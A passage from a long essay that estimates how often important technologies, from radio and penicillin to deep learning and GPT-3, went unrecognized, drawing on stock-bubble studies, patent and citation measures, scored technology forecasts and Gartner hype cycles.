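Two of their other results make it more believable that these bubbles were connected to the innovations. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical and when the public knew more about it when it went on sale. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), a press release from the journal's publisher, adds that better-known innovations were also more likely to have a bubble at all. Investors who wanted to buy anything new would have been about as excited by minor improvements.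 Firms also raised new capital during the bubbles, and raised more when the bubble was bigger, so investors were giving companies money to use as well as trading existing shares.

Still, 73 percent is not the same thing as a recognition rate, and several things could push the true figure up or down.

Some of the bubbles probably had other causes. Shares in single companies rise and fall for all sorts of reasons, and a firm that introduced nothing might have shown a similar pattern in the same years. Let f be the share of firms that would have had a bubble anyway. If overlooked innovations had bubbles only by this kind of coincidence, the miss rate is

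m = 0.27 ÷ (1 − f)

The miss rate rises to 34 percent with f at 0.2 and to 54 percent with f at 0.5. The right value of f would come from a group of similar firms without an innovation. Bubbles are much rarer in whole industries than in single firms. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?*, examined American stock prices from 1792 to 2024 and concluded that large booms followed by a crash that wipes out the gains are "extremely rare". This is consistent with the 73 percent, because milder rises and falls in one company's shares are much more common, but it means the rate depends heavily on how large a swing counts as a bubble.

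Other innovations may have won recognition without a bubble. If investors correctly saw an innovation's value, the share price would rise and stay up, and a test that looks for a rise followed by a fall would miss it. Goetzmann and colleagues report that booms do not reliably predict crashes, so this can't be rare. The test could also miss innovations from large companies. Investors might think very highly of one new product without the company's shares moving much, because most of its profits come from elsewhere.

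The speed of adoption also affects whether a technology has a stock bubble. Pastor and Veronesi's *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* presents a model in which bubbles appear even though investors behave sensibly. Nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be. While only a few firms use it, investors can spread that risk across many holdings, and the chance of an enormous success pushes prices up. As adoption by the whole economy becomes likely, investors can no longer avoid the risk, so they want a higher return and prices drop, even though the technology is succeeding. Bubbles in the model are largest when uncertainty is high and adoption is fast, and Pastor and Veronesi find support in the spread of American railroads (1830 to 1861) and the internet (1992 to 2005). A technology that everyone expected to matter in forty years, as some people expected of solar cells,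 might never have a bubble.

Accounting for timing would raise the miss rate. RCA's great rise began in 1926, about six years after regular broadcasting started and thirty years after Marconi's first demonstrations in London. Aviation companies rushed to the stock market in 1927, more than 23 years after Kitty Hawk. A bubble shows that investors had noticed a technology by then, but not that they noticed it within five years. Sorescu and colleagues also start from the date an innovation went on sale, so they can't detect earlier neglect, which made up nearly all of the neglect of an invention like penicillin.

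### What investors were right about

Investors can bid up a share price while having serious doubts about the company. A share might trade at ten times its old price because buyers expect the company to succeed, or because they see a one-in-ten chance that it will be worth a hundred times the old price. Some economists explain the prices of the late 1990s in the second way. On that view, a boom is evidence that investors thought the technology might matter greatly, so they had not overlooked it.

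Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, says in Tech Brew's *What history tells us about an AI bubble* (2025) that bubbles are not inevitable around every new technology, but look more inevitable around those the public regards as "transformative" from the start. If he is right, people decide that a technology is important before they speculate on it, which is a reason to treat a boom as a sign that the technology was recognized.

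It also matters whose recognition a boom reflects. Bell's shareholders in 1879 were rich. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's figures, even the smaller ones held an average of more than $1,100 in shares, three times an American worker's annual earnings. By the late 1990s almost anyone could buy internet shares, and venture capital firms less than five years old made 40 percent of all venture investments in 2000, up from 10 percent in the early 1990s. The telephone figures cover a few hundred wealthy people in and around Boston, compared with a large part of the American public for the internet.

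Booms support the view that people often grasp an invention's importance but misjudge what will come of it. Shareholders in eToys, an online toy shop, correctly expected that people would one day buy toys online but misjudged who would sell them. In February 2000 the stock market valued eToys at $7.7 billion, about a third more than the Toys "R" Us chain. eToys had taken in $30 million in 1999, an amount Toys "R" Us could take in within a day. eToys shut down in March 2001.

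*Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) used a sample of more than a million patents and found that during bubbles, an innovation raises its creator's share price by 40 percent more than later outcomes justify. The share prices of competing firms barely move, although their profits suffer. Investors recognized that the innovations were valuable but did not work out which firms they would hurt. Haddad and colleagues attribute this to disagreement among investors. Each thinks he knows which firm will win and pays too much for it, while investors' views of the losers have little effect on prices.

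### Technologies nobody could buy into

Many important technologies had no share price of their own because private companies, universities, governments or very large firms developed them. Excluding these technologies changes the count a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of the 58 technologies had a specialized, publicly traded firm, and that 21 of those 30 had a boom.

| Treatment of the 28 technologies with no such firm | Misses | Total | Miss rate |
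|---|---|---|---|
| Count them all as overlooked | 37 | 58 | 64% |
| Leave them out | 9 | 30 | 30% |
| Count them all as recognized | 9 | 58 | 16% |

Counting every technology on the list without a boom as a miss would give a miss rate of 64 percent. But stock prices could not show whether investors recognized most of those technologies, so it is better to leave out the ones the market could not assess.

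Restricting the sample to technologies with a pure play isn't neutral, because someone has to believe in a technology before founding a company devoted to it. The restricted sample leaves out inventions so thoroughly ignored that nobody founded a firm, which makes the miss rate look lower than it is. Sorescu and colleagues' sample has the same gap, since it excludes innovations with no parent firm on a stock exchange. If their 51 innovations had 51 unlisted counterparts that observers overlooked twice as often, the combined miss rate would be about 41 percent instead of 27. But observers could equally have overlooked the unlisted ones less often, since insulin and the atomic bomb also had no pure play and neither went unrecognized.

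Lists of major innovations can also favor recognized ones. A product that caused a sensation on the stock exchange leaves price records, newspaper articles and company histories, which people compiling lists decades later can easily find. Lists of commercial innovations may therefore oversample successful recognition by an unknown amount, whereas collections of anecdotes oversample failures of recognition.

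### Patents and technical books

Patents offer a much longer list than any historian could draw up, with an exact date for every entry. The problem is to decide which ones were important. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou and two colleagues used the wording of American patents since 1840. They looked for patents that differ from the ones before them and resemble the ones that come after. Roughly,

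importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

A patent that introduces the vocabulary of a new field scores high because its wording is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones. The highest-scoring patents, called "breakthroughs", cluster in electricity and transportation in the 1880s, in chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and in computers and communications after 1980. The method doesn't rely on citations, which American patents have recorded consistently only since the late 1940s.

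This is a very good sampling frame because no human judge decides which patents were important. But it can't measure recognition directly. A patent gets a high score only if other inventors followed it within the years the researchers chose to examine, so a patent that everyone ignored for thirty years would not be on the list of breakthroughs. The measured miss rate among specialists would therefore be near zero, whatever the true rate was. Researchers could get around this by scoring every patent over both five and fifty years and counting those that look important only over fifty.

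Economists also value a patent by how far its owner's share price moves when the government grants it and investors can read the full details. This comes close to the blind test that a study of recognition needs, because investors judge minor patents as well as major ones within days, before anyone knows how they will turn out. Patents that moved share prices more later received more citations from other patents, so investors had some idea of which ones mattered. The measure works only for companies with traded shares, and it captures a patent's value to its owner, which may be small even when the invention is worth a great deal to everyone else. Haddad and colleagues' results show that it also becomes unreliable in a bubble.

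Technical books reflect the judgment of publishers, who bring out a manual on a new technology when they expect enough engineers and technicians to want to learn it. *Read All about It!!*, a 2011 paper by the economist Michelle Alexopoulos, used library catalogs to count the new technology titles published in the United States each year from the 1950s to the 1990s. She found that the books tend to appear at about the time a technology goes on the market, and that investment and productivity rise after the number of new titles does.

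That order of events is mild evidence of early recognition, since authors and publishers were acting before the benefits showed up in the economy. It doesn't show what share of technologies they missed, because Alexopoulos counted books by field, and many new books on computing could appear while an important idea within computing was completely neglected. Matching each invention on a list to the first book about it would be a simple extension.

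### Scientific papers that waited decades

Citations show whether other scientists used a paper, and researchers have counted them for tens of millions of papers. Papers that go almost uncited for years and then become popular are called "sleeping beauties". *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke et al., 2015) searched for them in 22 million papers spanning more than a century. Earlier studies had used arbitrary cutoffs, such as a maximum number of citations over a set number of years, and had found few cases. Ke and colleagues used a continuous score instead.

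Let c(t) be the number of citations a paper receives in year t after publication, and let T be the year in which it receives the most. Draw a straight line from c(0) to c(T), and call its height in year t L(t). The score is

B = the sum, from t = 0 to T, of (L(t) − c(t)) ÷ max(1, c(t))

A paper has a high B if its citations stay far below the line for a long time. For example, if a paper gets no citations for ten years, counting the year of publication, and then peaks at 20 in year 10, the line rises by 2 a year and B is 0 + 2 + 4 + ... + 18 = 90. If the paper's yearly citations had instead risen by two each year to 20, they would have followed the line and B would be zero. Dividing by c(t) gives extra weight to years with almost no citations.

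Scores computed in this way form a continuous range with no natural break between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so any miss rate calculated from them depends on where one chooses to set the cutoff. The study concludes that delayed recognition is not exceptional. It also found that the scientists who eventually took up these papers often worked in a different discipline from the author's.

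Two famous papers near the top of their ranking show why a late burst of citations may not mean neglect. In 1935, Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. Citations of their paper rose sharply in the 1990s, but the *New York Times* ran a story about it in May 1935, before it was in print, and Niels Bohr published a reply within months. Physicists knew the paper well but for a long time had few experiments to do with it. The second paper, published by William Hummers and Richard Offeman in 1958, describes a method for making graphite oxide. Scientists began citing it in large numbers after physicists isolated graphene in 2004, because the method was a convenient step toward making the new material. Graphene research did not exist in 1960, so nobody then was overlooking the method's use in it. Rosenberg's point about the laser and glass fiber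 applies here too.

*Bias against Novelty in Science* (2017), by Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan, bears more directly on whether people are slowest to recognize the most original work. The study covered all the research articles from 2001 in a large database and counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with a higher score for less likely combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the 1 percent most cited in the long run, but less likely in the first few years. Scientists in other fields cited them more than usual, but scientists in the papers' own fields did not.

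Specialists, then, seem to recognize unfamiliar work later, which would delay recognition of the most transformative technologies. The stock market evidence suggests the opposite, since more radical innovations had bigger bubbles. Both results can be true because investors were judging products on sale, whose purpose sellers had every reason to explain, while scientists were judging papers that might not lead anywhere. Papers often appear well before a working technology exists, so citation delays probably exaggerate how long people overlook technologies.

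### A range for the miss rate

The table sets out the available proxies, including the sales figures and famous cases already discussed.

| Proxy | Whose judgment | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales took off within five years, in 30 American markets | Buyers | 83% did not | Far too high, because buyers waited for price and quality |
| Bubble in the parent firm's shares (Sorescu and colleagues) | Investors in listed companies | 27% had none | Could be too high or too low |
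| Booms among 58 innovations (Goldfarb and Kirsch) | Investors and the press | Strong in radio, none in insulin or the laser | Counts recognized technologies as misses where investors had no firm or story |
| Eight famous cases, after checking | All four groups | 12.5% missed by everyone | Writers chose them as tales of neglect, and eight is very few |
| Similarity of later patents | Other inventors | No rate | List leaves out patents that nobody followed |
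| New technical titles | Authors and publishers | Appear near commercial launch | Counts fields, not inventions |
| Late citations | Scientists | Common, with no natural cutoff | Includes papers that were known but not yet useful |
| Early citations of novel papers | Scientists | Slower than for other papers | Covers ideas more than working technology |

Only the stock market study combines a reasonably systematic list with a yes-or-no measure of something like recognition. It is therefore the natural starting point, and the other evidence can suggest how far to adjust its estimate. If half of the 14 innovations without a bubble were recognized anyway, as insulin and the laser were, then 7 of the 51 innovations were missed, or 14 percent. If instead all 14 were missed, and a quarter of the 37 bubbles (about 9) were coincidences or came more than five years late, then 23 were missed, or 45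 percent.

The estimated miss rate among investors is therefore about 15 to 45 percent. The fractions behind this estimate are judgments, and sampling error alone would widen the range to about 7 to 59 percent. A miss rate above one half remains possible, but only if several errors all made the estimate too low.

The share of important technologies that every group overlooked must be lower than the share that investors overlooked, since a technology noticed by any one group doesn't count. Specialists and governments took several of the famous inventions seriously while investors were still doubtful or had nothing to buy. Of the eight famous cases, only penicillin was overlooked by every group. A share of roughly 5 to 20 percent seems plausible, though the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the investor range.

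Both ranges apply to technologies that had reached the market or at least been shown to work in public, and most of the innovations sampled were much less important than electricity. The ranges would be higher for the years between a first publication and a usable product, when penicillin went unnoticed. They also reflect only whether people recognized a technology's importance, so investors who bought radio shares in the 1920s count as having recognized radio even if they had no idea how stations would pay for their programs.

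## How often did early excitement turn out to be wrong?

Investors who overlooked only 15 to 45 percent of major innovations may have been good judges, or they may have got excited about nearly everything. Finding out which requires checking what became of the technologies that people hailed. Old forecasts are useful for this because forecasters wrote down what they expected to happen and usually by when, and several researchers have gone back to check.

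Rosenberg wrote that "the vast majority of attempts at innovation fail", and Mokyr, in his reply, said that 70 percent of new products that reach the shops vanish within a year. Mokyr's figure shows how often companies misjudge their customers. It is not the false alarm ratio for technologies that people expected to change the world, because nobody expects that of an ordinary consumer product.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

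In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely to arrive in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight judges from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "Not Yet", and a 5 meant "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

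About 45 percent of the forecasts passed in Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and a wide range of uses for lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive ground-based defense against ballistic missiles.

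People didn't know the laser's uses at first, and Rosenberg thought that nobody in 1960 could have listed them, but at least some people had a fair idea within a decade. In 1967, Kahn and Wiener listed measurement, communication, cutting and welding. They also suggested that worldwide communication might run on "lasers, and light pipes", which is roughly what happened.

Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than a 45 percent success rate warrants. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion arguing "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser doubts that they meant only, say, a 70 percent chance for most items, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which it describes as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range covers probabilities from 17 to 83 percent. If everything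 on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the original hundred a better than 83 percent chance, and at least 83 of them should have come true. Muehlhauser notes that untrained people are better calibrated on general knowledge questions, where they are right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure.

Accuracy also varied widely by subject. Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) thought that someone in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected much more change than came, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

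Kahn and Wiener may have been about equally bold in every field, with their forecasts for computing turning out better than those for medicine because computing advanced fast enough to match them. This is a simpler explanation than that they understood computers better than medicine. Anyone who makes equally bold forecasts in every field will seem to be a good judge of whichever field advances most.

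Kahn and Wiener predicted that each innovation would arrive, not that it would transform society, so the 55 percent of predictions that failed are not quite false alarms in the sense used here. The judges gave satellite television as much credit as the business computer. If people had hailed all hundred innovations as transformative, the false alarm ratio would have been well above 55 percent.

### Larger collections of forecasts

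Other samples give similar results. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with later events and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise helped little, and expertise in the particular subject did not help at all. People who predicted that things would stay the same were right about as often as people who predicted change, which suggests that scepticism is not a safer default.

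The US Defense Department paid for a much larger scoring of forecasts, which Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group completed in 2012. Her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and was able to check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess. A related journal article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two mattered. Forecasts based on numerical data were more accurate than those from qualitative methods, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but the data did not show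 why.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a similar study for Open Philanthropy, then checked 435 forecasts from 16 well-known documents, all looking at least ten years ahead. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, the event had to fall inside it.

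| Scoring | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890 to 1940 | Fulfilled or on the way | Under 50% |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins, all subjects | 435, from 1964 to 2000 | Happened close enough to the forecast date | 35% |
| Mullins, technology only | 128 | Same | 37% |
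| Mullins, RAND study of 1964 | 61 | Same | 16% |
| Mullins, NASA's *Outlook for Space* | 28 | Same | 68% |

The gap between the last two rows is large. The think tank RAND asked experts what they expected, while NASA extrapolated from data, and Mullins concludes that trend analysis is more accurate than expert opinion. Her sample makes that hard to establish, because nearly all of its expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so the difference could be due to RAND's questions or its choice of experts. NASA also had an advantage because it was forecasting technology that it was paying to develop.

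Her finding that forecasts did equally well at any distance is also weaker than it looks, because longer forecasts were allowed a larger error. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34 percent of the time, and those for more than twenty years ahead 36 percent. But a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and still count as a success, whereas one made in 1967 for 2000 could be off by almost ten. With the same margin for both, the longer forecasts would probably have done worse, as they had in the Defense Department's study.

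### Wrong about the date, or wrong about the thing

Mullins's rule counts a forecast as wrong whether the event came fifteen years late or never came, but anyone preparing for a technology should treat these errors very differently. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates the technical basis of the internet to the 1960s, almost three decades before it opened to commercial use and spread widely. People did not consider the internet inherently disruptive when it was introduced, and it became so only with the web browser. Someone who predicted in 1970 that computer networks would transform daily life by 1980 would have raised a false alarm, but would still have been a better guide than the people who paid no attention.

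Experts seem to get the date wrong more often than the event. Fye and colleagues found that expert-based methods produced the most forecasts of events that later happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This makes sense, because an engineer knows what is feasible and who is working on it, but the date depends on money, regulation and customers. A trend line partly captures the effects of those factors even if nobody understands them.

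Fye et al. and Mullins both report that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This is weak evidence that forecasters aren't too optimistic about dates, because an error in timing can be measured only for an event that has happened.

 

Human hibernation has no date of arrival, so it drops out of the comparison, and the most over-optimistic forecasts drop out with it.

Some forecasts fail even though the technology works. Kay observed in 1998 that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible "but we don't want them". Other forecasts are right about the technology but wrong about its consequences. Wise found that people predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. This fits the history of radio and the computer, which people saw were important long before they understood their main uses.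 It also suggests a forecast that a technology will transform society deserves less trust than a forecast that it will exist.

### How well can anyone score old forecasts?

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's 2018 study to learn how far to trust long-range forecasts, and he was disappointed. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) explains why he learned so little from it and from similar studies.

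Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters that year also predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that only plays chess well would qualify. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to mark right or wrong. Mullins's team had a different problem with the RAND study, which predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984. The bazooka dates from 1942, so her researchers assumed they must be misreading the forecast.

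Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1980 report forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but Mullins's team found figures only for other years. Her team left 326 of 761 usable forecasts unchecked, for lack of time or information. The success rate would be 20 percent if all of those had failed and 63 percent if all had succeeded. Neither extreme is likely. But a technology that failed probably leaves fewer records than one that succeeded, so the true rate may well be below the 35 percent found among the checked forecasts.

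Forecasters also rarely state how confident they are, so it is hard to judge a record of being right half the time, which is good for someone who claimed 50 percent confidence but poor for someone who claimed 90. There is usually no baseline for judging their accuracy either, and without one, anyone can score well by predicting only what is almost certain, such as that the world will have more than 5 billion people in ten years. Fye and colleagues and Mullins both compared their forecasters with random guessing, but Muehlhauser does not find their versions of random guessing convincing. He would prefer a poll of educated people from the time or a simple extrapolation, but neither exists for most old forecasts.

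A forecaster's accuracy score can depend more on who grades the forecasts than on the forecasts themselves. Dan Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 percent. Kurzweil had claimed 86 percent in a review of his own predictions for 2009. Luu accuses him of "rounding up" facts in his own favor. Strict and generous graders could disagree about nearly any forecast worded as loosely as those of 1964.

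So the hit rates in the table are rough. Still, none of the broad collections reaches 50 percent, even though different people scored them under different rules.

### Hype cycles

The research firm Gartner publishes an annual chart, called a hype cycle, that comes closer to a list of hailed technologies than forecasts do. It places new technologies along a curve of public expectations. After a trigger, excitement rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", then falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and practical adoption gradually follows. The charts go back to 1995, and Gartner's analysts drew each one without knowing how its technologies would turn out.

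Michael Mullany, an investor at Icon Ventures, reviewed twenty years of Gartner's hype cycle charts, covering more than 200 technologies. His article, which Machine Learning Times reprinted as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), begins with the first chart, from 1995. Object-oriented programming, a way of organizing software, is now too common to remark on, while "emergent computing" has disappeared from public view. Speech recognition seemed nearly ready in 1995 but took decades longer. Icon Ventures says Gartner's predictions held up "not that well."

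According to a summary on the ipSpace blog, *Worth Reading* (2020), Mullany found that many technologies on Gartner's charts died out, while major ones went unnoticed even as they were becoming mainstream. Gartner's business is to spot important technologies, so its misses are some evidence that even professional observers' excitement can be a poor guide to importance. However, the charts mostly cover information technology for companies, and few of the entries, including those that survived, would count as transformative. Mullany, an investor with a stake in the industry, also decided for himself which technologies were major, and a historian might have chosen differently.

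In a later article, quoted in Velcro City's *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, Mullany looked at the hype cycle charts from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle. He thinks people believe in it because their memories are selective. The same selection bias makes people believe that important inventions are overlooked at first. People remember that the internet recovered after the crash of 2000 because they still use it, but few remember the technologies that never recovered. The hype cycle is therefore no reason to expect a disappointing technology to succeed if its supporters are patient.

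Academic tests also give Gartner's model little support. *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) pointed out that the curve combines two separate theories, one in which expectations shoot up and collapse, and another in which the technology's performance improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. It checked the combination against a series of Gartner's own charts. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for the pattern in Gartner's records again and found inconsistencies in them. It still treated peaks of excitement and disappointment as real and worth studying, so the weak part of the model is the claim that technologies pass through the stages in a regular order.

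### What fewer misses would cost

Early excitement was usually wrong, at least about the date, but investors seem to have noticed most important innovations. Both findings can be true because transformative technologies are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 1,000 new technologies prove transformative, and that observers hail 14 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980. They have recognized most of the transformative technologies, but only one in eight of the technologies they hailed is transformative.

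- They miss 6 of the 20, a miss rate of 30 percent, which is the middle of the range for investors.
- They hail 112 technologies, of which 14 succeed, or 12.5 percent. Their false alarm ratio is 87.5 percent.
- They ignore 888 technologies, of which 6 prove transformative, or about 0.7 percent.

A sceptic in this world who dismissed every hailed technology would be right seven times out of eight but would miss every transformative one among them. The observers' excitement is still informative, because it raises the chance that a technology is transformative from 2 percent, the rate for a technology picked at random, to 12.5 percent. A hailed technology is about eighteen times as likely to be transformative as an ignored one.

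The observers could miss less by lowering the threshold at which they call a technology transformative. The table shows the same observers with a higher and a lower threshold, again with invented numbers.

| Threshold for hailing a technology | Transformative ones hailed, of 20 | Others hailed, of 980 | Miss rate | Share of hailed technologies that succeed | Chance that an ignored one is transformative |
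|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 20 | 60% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Middle | 14 | 98 | 30% | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| Low | 18 | 294 | 10% | 5.8% | 0.3% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches six more transformative technologies but adds 78 false alarms, or 13 for each one caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches only four more and adds 196 false alarms, or 49 for each. The ratio rises because the observers have already hailed the most obvious candidates, and the remaining ones look more and more like the technologies that come to nothing.

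Whether 49 false alarms are worth one extra catch depends on what each mistake costs. Let M be the harm from missing a transformative technology, F the cost of a false alarm, and p the chance that a given technology is transformative. Hailing it is worthwhile if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm, the observers should hail any technology with at least a 1 in 50, or 2 percent, chance of being transformative. That includes the extra 200 technologies between the middle and low thresholds, since 4 of them are transformative. If a miss does only 13 times as much harm, the cutoff rises to about 7 percent, and they should stop at the middle threshold. A low threshold therefore suits monitoring, where a false alarm does little harm, better than actions where a false alarm does more.

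The rarity of success matters as much as the threshold. If 100 of the 1,000 technologies were transformative, and observers still hailed 70 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, 70 of the 160 they hailed would succeed, or 44 percent. That is close to Kahn and Wiener's score, but these observers would be no more skilled than the ones who scored 12.5 percent. A low success rate among hailed technologies can mean that observers are gullible, or only that transformative technologies are rare.

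Only better judgment can reduce missed technologies and false alarms at the same time. If the observers at the middle threshold had hailed the same 14 transformative technologies but only half as many others, their success rate would have risen from 12.5 to 22 percent with no extra misses. The forecasting studies offer some help, since experts are better at predicting whether a technology will arrive and trend data are more useful for predicting when. But Mullins tried to build a model that would predict a forecast's accuracy from its method, subject, time frame and other attributes, and could not.

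## How early were advances in AI recognized?

Dated records survive of most first reactions to AI's milestones, and many of the people who reacted also made forecasts that researchers can now score. Four milestones give a rough timeline: an image-recognition program in 2012, a network design called the transformer in 2017, the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. People usually name these four, so, like the airplane and the telephone, they can show what kinds of mistakes observers made but not how often.

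### The 2012 image contest

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, and training adjusts the connections between them to make the network's answers more accurate. "Deep learning" means using networks with many layers. In October 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet contest with such a network. Programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories, with five guesses per photograph. The Toronto network missed the right label 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

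Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that specialists at the 2012 contest workshop "vigorously debated" what this result meant. The main question was whether a network that could name the object in a photograph would also help locate several objects in one picture. Girshick and colleagues answered it about a year later by building a detector around a similar network. It scored 53.7 percent on a standard test, compared with 35.1 percent for an older method that started from the same candidate regions. Most of the competing entries in ImageNet's 2013 detection contest also used such networks.

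Speech researchers had taken deep networks seriously earlier. In 2011 a team at Microsoft used one to cut the error rate on a standard speech recognition test from 24 percent to about 16 percent, after more than a decade without much progress. Their colleague John Platt said that this "really made the speech people sit up and take notice", according to a 2013 article in Communications of the ACM.

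Companies recognized the advance within two months. In December 2012, from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, Hinton auctioned a small company he had set up with his students (Metz 2021, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*). Baidu, Microsoft, Google and the start-up DeepMind bid, and Google won with $44 million, according to a company blog at 3M. Google wanted the company for its research on deep networks, according to the University of Toronto's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. By March 2013, Ed Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had told Wired that deep learning had "revolutionized language understanding and language translation" (reproduced in UW CSE's *Google Hires Brains that Helped Supercharge Machine Learning*, 2013).

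The press also recognized the advances quickly. On November 24, 2012, the *New York Times* ran a front-page article by Markoff (2012), *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*. Markoff described a drug-discovery contest that Hinton's students had won, a Swiss program that beat people at identifying German traffic signs, and a lecture in China during which a computer turned an American scientist's English into spoken Mandarin. He did not mention the ImageNet win. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, told him that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed". Markoff also noted that some computer scientists in the 1960s had thought workable AI was ten years away, and that a wave of AI start-ups had collapsed in the 1980s.

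The psychologist Gary Marcus published a sceptical reply in the *New Yorker* within days. In *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?*, Marcus (2012) accepted that the technique worked but doubted how far it would go. He called it only part of what intelligent machines would need, because it had no way to represent causes and no obvious way to draw logical inferences. That was a fair description of the networks of 2012.

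Governments were slower. The White House published a report on the future of AI in October 2016 and China announced a national AI plan in July 2017, both just within the five-year limit used for the older inventions.

By that limit, every group recognized deep learning if we count from 2012. But convolutional networks, the type that won the contest, were already reading handwritten checks for banks in the 1990s. Girshick and colleagues write that these networks then fell out of fashion as researchers turned to a rival method. Counted from the 1990s, specialists neglected neural networks for more than a decade, much as doctors neglected penicillin. Some of the delay was understandable, since the networks needed faster computers and the millions of labeled pictures that the internet made available, just as the laser needed glass fiber. But there was also prejudice. Around the time of the Toronto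 win, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

### The transformer and GPT-3

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in the paper "Attention Is All You Need". Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, so engineers can spread training over many processors and build much larger networks. The paper presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate, but ended with plans to try it on images, audio and video.

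Newspapers hardly noticed the transformer, but specialists did and began using it. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it in June 2018, and Google released a transformer called BERT that October and was using it in its search engine a year later. The transformer's reception resembles the transistor's, since both were components whose value outsiders could not easily see.

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, was a much larger transformer trained to predict the next word of a text. Surprisingly, it could often perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its instructions. Developers with early access posted many demonstrations on social media that July, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that the hype was "way too much". He added that AI would change the world and that GPT-3 was only an early glimpse. In August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that GPT-3 had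 no idea what it was talking about. In September, Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, bought an exclusive license to GPT-3.

Hardly anyone in the field overlooked GPT-3, but few people outside it could try the model because OpenAI kept a waiting list until November 2021. Lawmakers seem to have missed that one model could serve many purposes. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no rules for general-purpose models, although OpenAI had been selling selected developers access to GPT-3 for most of a year. The final law of 2024 has a chapter on general-purpose models.

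### Can reviewers spot the influential papers?

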